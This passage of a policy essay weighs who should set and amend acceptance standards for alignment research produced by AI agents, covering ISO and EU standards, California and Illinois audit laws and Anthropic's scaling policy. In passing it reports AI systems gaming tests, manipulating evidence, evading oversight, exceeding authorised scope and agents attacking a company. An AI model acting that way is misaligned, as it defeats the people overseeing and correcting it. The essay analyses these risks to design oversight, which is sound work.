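The objection is strongest against detailed technical rules written by people with no experience of frontier AI, and weaker against requirements that would stay useful as tests change. Examples are logging every attempt, using a test the agent cannot access and giving assessors the unfavourable results. An institute with experienced researchers could write these requirements now and leave the choice of benchmark to people who can update it quickly.

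Ball's own complaint in June also shows a drawback of waiting. A government that decides whether the public may use a model is already applying some standard, even if nobody has written it down. If officials are going to intervene anyway, disclosing their criteria helps developers and makes it easier for the public to criticise those criteria.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would give the US government a clearer role. The Future of AI Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law, which might make it harder for an administration to neglect. It would also expand federal authority to hire technical AI experts. The standards the bill supports would be voluntary. In September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on another AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

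The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among those who introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements vary with the developer's size and include risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits.

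In mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined package could be eligible for a floor vote in December. Eleven related bills had cleared another committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

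Under the bill, the government's main role would be to license competing verification organisations, and it could revoke their licences, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model. The bill sets one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and leaves the testing methods to the verifiers. That makes the tests easier to update, but "adequate" is too vague to determine whether a developer may rely on the deception method. Each verifier would have to work out its own threshold unless an institute published one.

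Fathom says in its statement that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". This would be a reasonable way to correct mistakes with many products, but in alignment the failure that exposes a careless verifier might be the catastrophe that the bill is meant to prevent. Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A published minimum for alignment evidence would be one way to do this, because an assessor could apply it to an alignment method before anyone used that method to train a model.

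## Could standards bodies or licensed auditors do it?

A government that wants a published minimum can ask a standards body to write it, as the EU has done for its AI Act, or approve private auditors and let them propose the methods, as California has begun to do. Illinois has mandated a yearly audit. None of these arrangements yet includes a rule for relying on a result like the deception method, though some could include one.

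### How a formal standard is made

An ISO standard starts as a proposal, usually from one of ISO's member bodies, which are national standards organizations. If enough of them vote for the project and offer experts, a committee gives it to a working group, which writes drafts and revises them in response to comments. The national bodies then vote on a full draft in a twelve-week ballot. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO then publishes the standard, sometimes after another vote on the final text, and reviews it at least every five years.

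ISO normally allows up to three years to develop a standard. Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, specifies how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or uses. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published it in December 2023, six years after they set up their joint AI committee. The committee also worked on other standards in that time, including one on AI terminology that appeared only in July 2022.

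CEN and CENELEC follow similar steps, with a public enquiry on the draft and then a formal vote. Their standards can also have legal force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published AI Act standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for publication in the EU's Official Journal. An organisation that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

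The first of these standards, EN 18286, took more than three years.

| Date | Progress of EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
| Autumn 2025 | A draft goes out for public comment |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the standard |
| July 2026 | They publish it |
| 14 October 2026 | It becomes applicable under the AI Act |

The first date, from the JRC (the Commission's research service), and the last, from Digital Policy Alert (2026), are 41 months apart. Between July 2023 and May 2025, Anthropic went from Claude 2 to Claude 4 through Claude 3, 3.5 and 3.7, averaging a new generation every five or six months. At that pace, about seven generations would appear between the request for a standard and the date it takes legal effect. Test procedures change faster, since Anthropic's researchers took about four months to replace their rules for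 judging agents' work.

### Delay and the emergency route

The AI Act standards were originally due in August 2025, but *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that they were behind schedule by April of that year. Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames the delay on the standards' complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work. This last problem would probably be worse for a standard for AI-generated alignment research, because there is almost nothing to adapt.

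To speed up their work, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a small group of experts already active in it would finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. The boards hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

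This shows that a standards body can hurry, but a serious flaw found during the enquiry may then be published and corrected only later. CMS, a law firm, reports that several members of the technical committee warned of damage to consensus and serious unintended consequences. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several of the key people opposed the decision.

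The backlog also kept out new subjects. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the technical board stopped registering proposals not directly linked to the AI Act request. The pause was to last until the enquiry on the requested standards was over and the working group had dealt with the comments. Anyone proposing a standard for automated alignment research that autumn would almost certainly have had to wait, even with a finished draft.

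### Managing research and judging a finding

EN 18286 would not have helped with the deception method even if it had arrived on time. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it concerns an organisation's quality management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and records that keep its work up to standard. It also supports the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, rather than the separate rules for general-purpose models. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) includes a mapping for organisations that already use ISO/IEC 42001, another management standard.

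A management standard for alignment research could require a developer to document how it reviews agents' results, name the people responsible, log every attempt and investigate failures. An auditor could check all of that without knowing much about deception. But as with the White House accord, the developer's own rule for accepting results could be too lenient. If that rule allowed any method that improves scores on three public benchmarks, the developer could pass the audit with a method that only teaches models to do well on those benchmarks.

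Management standards are still worth having. Logs can expose cheating only if someone keeps them, and good records make it much easier for an expert to examine a finding later. But a certificate could mislead people if a developer cited it as evidence that the research itself was sound.

Standards bodies write standards for findings in other fields, and have long published methods for testing materials such as steel, where laboratories can measure identical samples and see how closely their results agree. Parts of alignment research are similar. A committee could settle how to prompt a model, how often to repeat a test and how to grade the answers, which safety institutes also need to agree on. Laboratories could then run the procedure on one openly available model and compare their figures. This would be a real gain, but it would not settle what threshold to set or whether we can infer anything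 about a larger model from the result.

### What a committee can agree on

ISO defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no important group still firmly opposed on a substantial point. That works well when members mainly want compatibility. If two plug designs are equally safe, most countries gain by settling on either one. Safety thresholds are different because members can disagree about where to set them and also be worse off if the choice is wrong.

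Suppose 20 national bodies vote under the ISO rule on the share of false answers that the deception method must remove. Five want 80%, five want 60%, five want 50% and five want 30%. If each body accepts any requirement up to its preferred figure, a draft requiring 60% gets only ten votes and fails. A draft requiring 50% gets 15 votes and just passes, with exactly a quarter against. If one supporter changed sides, that draft would also fail, and the committee would be left with 30%.

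The strictest bodies might also refuse to endorse 50%. Ten would then vote against it, and only 30% could pass, with the five strictest opposed. If one more body found 30% too weak, no number could pass. The committee's easiest solution would then be wording everyone can accept, such as a requirement that each organisation set and document its own threshold. Real committees negotiate, and members sometimes change their minds when they see new data. Still, when experts disagree about how well a test predicts behaviour in future models, a consensus procedure will more readily produce definitions, record-keeping rules and measurement methods than a pass mark.

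### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21, the European AI committee, includes people from industry, small firms, universities and non-governmental organisations. EU law also gives a place to bodies that represent consumers and workers, among others. ANEC, which represents consumers, helped write EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The JRC notes that the Commission's request demanded measures to help groups other than large companies participate. This suggests that those groups could not easily take part without help.

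Time is the main obstacle. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings and comment on drafts for three years, while a university researcher usually has to fit this around other work. The emergency measures probably widened the gap, because the boards chose the small drafting group from people who were already active. Its members may have been the best people for the job, but they also had employers who could spare them.

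A company can shape the text without a majority. It can draft a difficult clause, which others then have to argue against, or it can object until the committee softens a requirement. Only countries vote at ISO, but a multinational company can send experts to several national bodies. In the example above, persuading one country out of 20 was enough to lower the threshold from 50% to 30%.

Outsiders also find it hard to see who argued for what. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint from people who had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. A committee writing an acceptance standard could reduce the problem by publishing its members' employers and its reasons for rejecting comments. Excluding companies would be a mistake, since few people outside them have run these experiments at scale.

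### The state laws

California and Illinois rely on auditors instead. Their three laws differ in what they demand of the auditor and of the developer.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for "independent verification organisations" | A public register of AI auditors | A yearly outside audit of large frontier developers |
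| Who writes the criteria | A state agency sets criteria for the organisations, which propose their own metrics | Auditors name the standards they use, and the agency can add professional rules | The developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks |
| Who approves the auditor | The state agency | Nobody assesses its work in advance, but the agency can remove it | The developer chooses one that meets the law's conditions |
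| Must developers take part? | No | The law does not itself require an audit | Yes |
| Main start date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

SB 813 comes closest to licensing. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must decide what qualifies an organisation and when to suspend one. It must consider technical expertise and conflicts of interest, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Applicants submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency can therefore reject an applicant with poor methods, but the law does not require it to publish a threshold that all applicants must use.

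An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have given the state a larger role in writing standards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a new state commission would have written minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards reflecting the best emerging practice. Legislators dropped the commission before the bill passed. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the resulting law a "voluntary flexible framework". Fathom, the nonprofit behind the licensing model in the FRONTIER Act, was also the source of this bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

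AB 1405 regulates the auditors' conduct. From 2029, only registered auditors may examine the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They must also report any important gaps in the evidence or access they had, and follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. No such standards exist for AI-generated alignment research, so an auditor would have to rely on its own protocol. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to the whole bill, calling the register premature while the field lacks objective standards.

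The Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, has more force. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit of whether it complies with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even $3 million is less than 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered, so bad publicity may worry developers more than the fine.

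Other governments may follow. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the US government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system would work there.

### Do these laws reach AI-generated research?

None of the three laws contains a rule for accepting alignment research, whether people or AI agents produce it. SB 813 requires the agency to consider how well an organisation assesses a system or model "in operation", but the deception method is a technique for training a model that does not exist yet. AB 1405 covers audits of controls, so it would apply to research only if another state law required a control on research.

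Illinois could reach such research indirectly. The state Senate passed a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that requires a developer's framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. An agent that designs training methods for its successor is a clear case of internal use. This version also requires the developer to review its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal use.

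If a developer promised in its framework to accept an agent's method only after a held-out test and a rerun by another team, the auditor could ask for the records of both. The Senate's text also forbids materially false statements about how a developer follows its framework, so a voluntary promise would have legal consequences. But the developer still writes the framework, so it can avoid those consequences by promising less.

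An outside standard could limit this freedom without another law. The Senate's text requires each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, and an existing California law has a similar rule. If ISO or a safety institute published an acceptance standard, developers would at least have to explain publicly whether and how they used it. AB 1405's auditors might also have to follow the standard once it was widely recognised.

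### External evaluation under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals more directly with outside testing. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it commit to external evaluations of models that could pose systemic risks, and to giving evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice, and that access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes.

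They match each of these terms to a level of access. They suggest black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a model with a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information when, for example, a decision to deploy depends on the evaluation. An assessor of the deception method would probably need the highest level if the developer wanted to cite the method as grounds for release. The levels are a proposal by researchers, so a developer can still argue that less access is appropriate.

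The Code exempts a developer from using external evaluators if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and could not find any. The second exemption is sensible while experts are scarce, since developers might otherwise hire unqualified ones. But it also means that a developer loses little if few evaluators can accept its terms. The EU AI Office can use its powers under the Act to question a developer's claim that it found no qualified evaluators.

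Like the American laws, the Code has no criteria for accepting research. It covers evaluations of a model, which usually happen after the developer has chosen the training methods.

### What a certificate is worth in court

A published standard gives courts something to measure a developer against. If the standard required a held-out test and the developer skipped it, someone harmed by the model could point to the omission. Without a standard, each side would bring experts to argue about what a careful developer would have done.

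The danger is that developers could use certification to avoid liability. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies would have certified AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later version replaced that defence with a presumption that developers had taken reasonable care. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the private bodies would have followed plans they wrote themselves, which the state's attorney general could not modify.

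Under the earlier formula for a developer's risk limit, B / (B + L), a developer with a gain of 1 and a loss of 20 accepts a risk of up to 4.8%. If certification halves its expected loss to 10, the limit rises to 1/11, or about 9.1%. The shield would then encourage developers to take more risk unless the certifier screened out more faulty results than the weaker threat of lawsuits let through. Supporters can reply that SB 813 now gives companies little reason to volunteer for assessment, and that a shield would give them one.

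In the enacted version, an audit done under an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit but not conclusive, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. This middle course seems a better fit for alignment research, where an auditor can follow every step correctly and still be wrong about a future model.

### Keeping auditors strict

If developers choose their auditors, auditors can win business by being easy to satisfy. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that this happens and that different incentives reduce it. Illinois nevertheless lets developers pick and pay their auditors. The Senate's text bars payment that depends on the findings and prohibits either party from having a financial interest in the other, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract.

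Having several auditors causes trouble even if all of them are honest. Say each has a 10% chance of missing the flaw in a faulty result, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can approach n auditors and use the most favourable opinion gets the result approved with probability:

1 − 0.9^n

The chance is 10% with one auditor and about 41% with five. This is the same problem as an agent resubmitting a useless method until it passes. A simple remedy would be to require developers to register each audit before it starts and publish its outcome, even if they end it early. None of the three laws clearly requires this for research results.

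A state agency could also test auditors before approving them. It could send every applicant the same set of experiments with known faults, such as test data in the training set or a missing record of failed attempts, and compare how many faults each one found. That would expose careless auditors, but it would reveal much less about how well they judge whether a method will work on a more capable model, because nobody knows the correct answers to check them against.

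Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier developers. AVERI has concentrated on how much an audit can establish, and proposes four assurance levels. The lowest is close to the limited outside testing that developers already allow, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty. These levels would make a lenient audit easier to recognise, since the public could see that a developer had bought only the lowest one. An acceptance standard could then require a higher level for a result that supports a release than for one that a developer only wants to try in training.

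Box-ticking is harder to prevent because a checklist also makes different auditors' results comparable. A proposal published in the National Law Review would put less weight on the checklist. Regulators would name prohibited conduct, such as a model misleading its overseers, and each firm would show how its controls prevent it. The proposal would also borrow a rule from finance, where firms name the person responsible for supervising an automated system. For the deception method, a named researcher would sign a statement explaining why the evidence was good enough for the next model. An auditor could then question that researcher about the part of the decision that no checklist covers, though the signature would not make a weak test stronger.

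## When should the standard be fixed, and who may change it?

An acceptance standard is most useful if its authors finish it before anyone knows which results it will reject. Once a company needs an AI-produced result to be accepted before it can make a valuable release, nearly everyone involved has a reason to lower the standard.

Suppose the standard requires the deception method to eliminate at least half of the false answers on the held-out test. Three weeks before the developer plans to start training its next model, the team finds that the method eliminates only 46%. The research team points out that 50% is within the margin of error. The outside assessor, who hopes to be invited back, wonders whether four points matter. Investors are expecting the new model, and officials have heard that a foreign competitor is close behind. Each of these arguments might be reasonable. But nobody would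 have questioned the threshold if the method had scored 54%, even though the margin of error would have made that result just as uncertain.

A year earlier, the same people might have agreed on 50% fairly easily, because none of them knew whose method would fall short. Setting the standard early only partly helps, though, because every developer knows in advance that a strict standard will sometimes slow it down, and it has an incentive from the start to accept more risk than society would want. That incentive is probably strongest when a release is close and the company can put a price on each week of delay.

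### When will the pressure be greatest?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher and suggests that such a system could also do alignment research. The target may slip, but OpenAI met its previous one, an automated "research intern" by September 2026, by its own measurements. A standard-setter starting in December 2026 would have about 15 months before the target date. A formal standard begun then would take effect in about May 2030 if it moved at the pace of the first AI Act standard.

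Financial pressure is already building. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of that, or roughly $190 million a day, is due within 12 months, whether or not the next model is ready.

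A share price also shows staff and investors how the market reacts to every delay. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97. They lost about 13% within a day without any bad news about a model. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, until about mid-May 2027, and the co-founders and larger holders may have to wait until November 2027. Some of the people judging alignment results in 2027 could therefore be about to sell shares whose price depends on the next release.

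OpenAI may also go public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026) reported in early October that OpenAI had postponed its share offering, an offering Altman thought ill-advised at the time. Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said the company expects to be ready in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Both companies could have public shareholders before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

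Anthropic's shareholders will have little formal power over its safety decisions. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, elects four of the seven directors. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The voting structure makes that promise more credible because investors cannot vote him out for keeping it, but the company must still pay its computing bills.

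Several groups of researchers think the time for effective oversight is running out. Chan, Clark, Hinton, Pachocki and others make this claim in a September 2026 paper. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, so the warning does not come only from the industry's critics. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) agree that "the window for oversight is shrinking" and worry that AI systems will improve faster than institutions can adapt. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. They claimed in their letter that the companies were close to fully automating that research.

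The RAND paper supports the warning better than it supports any particular date. Sarma and colleagues find that AI already does significant parts of AI research, but that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. They also find no systematic reporting on how much AI speeds up the work. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether they have one year or five. A standard that arrives too late may not affect the most important decisions, so this uncertainty is a reason to write one soon, as long as people can correct it later.

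### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known attempt by a developer to fix its safety rules early. The first version, published in September 2023, required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced a general promise to hold back with much narrower ones.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When the promise applied |
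|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" | If its models improved faster than it could follow its own safety procedures |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | Always |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
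| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay until it reduces risk at least as much as its competitors do | If all competitors with similarly capable models can make strong safety arguments |

The 2023 wording comes from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, and the rest comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Both new promises concern "highly capable" models, which could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

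Neither new promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind Anthropic, because Anthropic would then have no significant lead and its competitors would not all have strong safety arguments. This is also when a company would be most tempted to accept weak evidence. Some internal checks remain, since the board and the trust must both explicitly approve Anthropic's case for going ahead if it depends heavily on the risks that rivals pose anyway.

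Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In a post announcing the policy, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had been hard to apply, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible without help from governments. It could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

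These arguments are serious, and a pause by one company might do little good, but outsiders had relied on the earlier promise. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause. On the forum LessWrong, a reader discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some observers now consider developers' safety commitments worthless.

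Anthropic's revision of its policy shows that a developer can withdraw its own pledge without any outsider's consent, and can do so before the pledge becomes hard to keep. Anthropic made the change before its models reached the levels that would have required the hardest safeguards. The change does not show that the planned share offering influenced the decision, or that Anthropic's later decisions were less safe than they would have been under the old wording.

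Other parts of the policy lasted longer. In 2023 Anthropic described the safeguards for its third safety level, ASL-3, in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. It says the ASL-3 rules pushed it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it put the safeguards into use in May 2025. This is some evidence that a detailed rule, written early, can make a company do work it would otherwise put off. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the ASL-3 safeguards also took far fewer resources than those for the higher levels would probably have required.

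Even with ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that the safeguards came into use, so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the dangers at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting around a model's filters, and hardly at all from the few employees able to steal it. That may well be right, but when a developer relaxes a requirement just as it has to meet it, outsiders have difficulty telling whether the change corrected a mistake or was made for the developer's convenience.

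Version 3.0 also recommends "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, along with a careful check on whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry, does not promise to follow it alone, and does not define "very high". The recommendation applies to models that meet the "highly capable" definition. Anthropic may be close to that point, since METR estimates that it is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has reached it, because the definition uses a different baseline and AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up. Still, "very high" may have to be defined when AI systems are already doing much of the research, which would be a bad time to set the standard.

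### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision counts against the claim that commercial pressure always wins, because OpenAI was seeking around $30 billion from investors that autumn and, TechCentral.ie reports, was trying to close the deal before Anthropic went public.

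Pressure near a release can even raise a standard. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training and began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A recent accident makes the loss from a faulty decision easier to imagine, and a second accident that autumn would have been very embarrassing. OpenAI could also keep selling its existing models while it worked on the new one. It might have decided differently if the accident had happened two years earlier, or if a rival had just released a much better model.

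Unless OpenAI publishes the pass mark that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed a rule set in advance or decided after seeing the results. Knowing which it did would help them predict what it will do next time.

The decision also concerned a different kind of evidence. GPT-6.1 Astra visibly misbehaved, so OpenAI could see the problem. If the deception method only teaches models to pass deception tests, the test results will look good despite the flaw. A company that responds well to alarming results may still be too quick to believe reassuring ones, which are the results an acceptance standard mainly has to deal with.

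### What if the early criteria are wrong?

People often find out what they want from a piece of work only when they start grading it. Some evidence for this comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), though language models were far weaker then. The paper introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's answers. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then generates several possible checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of answers as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks, catching the bad answers without rejecting the good ones.

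Nine industry practitioners tried the tool on a task adapted from a real application. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but their criteria changed as they graded. This happened even to participants who graded some answers before writing any criteria down, and people went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before seeing what a model produces.

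Nine people are far too few to show how common or how large such changes are, and they were grading a model's answers rather than scientific research. But no release depended on their grades, so they probably changed their minds because they had learned something. A standard-setter should therefore expect honest people to want changes too.

Anthropic's experience suggests the same on a larger scale. The 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped several precise requirements, including one to spend 1% of a model's computing budget on drawing out its abilities, because the methods could quickly become outdated. Anthropic also gave up on having the board approve tests in advance, since the most accurate tests changed too often. By 2026 it had found its fixed capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company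 could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

This is a good argument against fixing every detail early, but a weaker one for waiting, because the people writing a standard can let their criteria change as they grade, before any release depends on the grades. For example, they could grade 50 of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents produced, argue about the disagreements and rewrite the criteria. Two people could then separately grade another 50 using the new wording. If they still disagreed often, the criteria would not be ready. All this might take a couple of months.

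A trial on old results cannot prepare the standard's authors for kinds of research that agents have not yet done. Some criteria will therefore prove wrong after the standard takes effect, and someone will need the power to change them.

### Rules for changing the standard

Almost anyone should be allowed to propose a change, including developers, who are usually the first to notice that a test has stopped working. But proposers should have to disclose which results awaiting a decision the change would affect.

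Relaxing a standard should require more approval than tightening it, because a rule that is too strict mostly burdens the developer, while one that is too lax puts other people at risk. A developer could reasonably replace a leaked held-out test within days and explain why afterwards. Lowering the required reduction in false answers from 50% to 40% should need the agreement of someone with no stake in the release, and perhaps 90 days' notice. Relaxing a standard should still be possible, since otherwise badly designed requirements could never be removed.

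It isn't always obvious whether a change makes a standard stricter or looser. A new deception test might be better at catching outright lies and worse at catching misleading omissions. One way to find out is to apply both versions of the standard to a set of past results and count how many go from fail to pass and how many from pass to fail. If six rejected methods would now pass and no accepted method would now fail, the change loosens the standard, even if its proponents describe it differently.

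A change to the standard should not turn an earlier failure into a pass. If the threshold falls to 45% after the deception method scores 46%, the method should still fail under the rule that applied when the developer submitted it. The developer could submit it again under the new rule, with a fresh held-out test. If the standard becomes stricter because the old test turned out to be broken, every result that passed because of that test has lost some of its support, and someone should reassess those still in use. These could include methods already built into released models, which a developer cannot quickly remove, so the standard would have to set a deadline for the review and require extra monitoring until then. If the standard becomes stricter only because the public is less willing to accept risk, it seems fairer to apply the new threshold just to later results.

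Exceptions need the same rules as amendments, because a standard with enough exceptions is a different standard. Suppose a method really removes 42% of false answers, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The method has about a 5% chance of scoring 50% or more by luck. Now suppose that results between 45% and 50% get an exception half the time. The chance of landing in that range is about 22%, so the total chance of acceptance is:

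0.05 + 0.5 × 0.22 ≈ 0.16

The official threshold is still 50%, but a method that falls short of it is now about three times as likely to get through.

Finally, the public should be able to see each change before it takes effect, with the old and new wording, the reasons, the names of those who approved it and any dissent. Anthropic's policy meets part of this requirement. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log, but it does not have to give advance notice. The entry for version 3.0 describes it as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the separate post for the details. That post was frank about the change, but the policy had reached version 3.1 by 2 April and version 3.4 by 8 July, and few outsiders will compare every version line by line.

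### Who should have the power to amend?

A developer, an outside body and a legislature would use this power very differently.

| | Developer (Anthropic's policy) | Outside body (ISO) | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy | Usually a national member body | Any member |
| Who must agree | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large majority of the national bodies that vote | A majority, often in two chambers |
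| Likely speed | Days or weeks | Months or years | Months or years |
| What the public sees | The new text and a change log | The published standard | Bills, amendments and usually votes |

Although a developer is best placed to repair a broken test, it is the worst party to decide whether to lower a threshold. It could limit its own power to lower thresholds without waiting for a law. For example, Anthropic's board now has to consult the trust before changing the policy, and the company could instead let the trust block any change that loosens the policy. The trust already chooses most of the directors, so this would be a fairly small step. Giving an outside evaluator the same right by contract would protect the public better, though the company might be free to end the contract.

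An outside body is a better judge of whether a proposed relaxation is justified, and it doesn't have to be as slow as ISO. A panel of seven that met monthly could decide most proposals within weeks and call an emergency meeting when an agent learned to cheat a test. But developers would lobby the panel, and it would probably depend on them for information, as today's evaluators do. Anthropic itself favours something like this in the long run. In its policy, it recommends that third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence so that they don't compete to have the weakest.

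A legislature has a democratic mandate, and its slowness is partly an advantage because no company can get a law changed in the three weeks before a training run. That slowness would be a serious problem if the law named a particular benchmark and agents learned to beat it. Legislators can also give in to lobbying, but their votes are usually public and recorded by name.

Legislators could write the procedure for changing benchmarks into law and leave the benchmarks themselves out. For example, a law could require notice and outside agreement before anyone relaxed an acceptance standard, and forbid changes made so that a result under review would pass. Technical guidelines could then change more often than the law. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly write such guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. If they did, a developer that wanted a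 lower threshold would have to persuade several governments, including some with no frontier developer to protect.

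## How could the work be divided?

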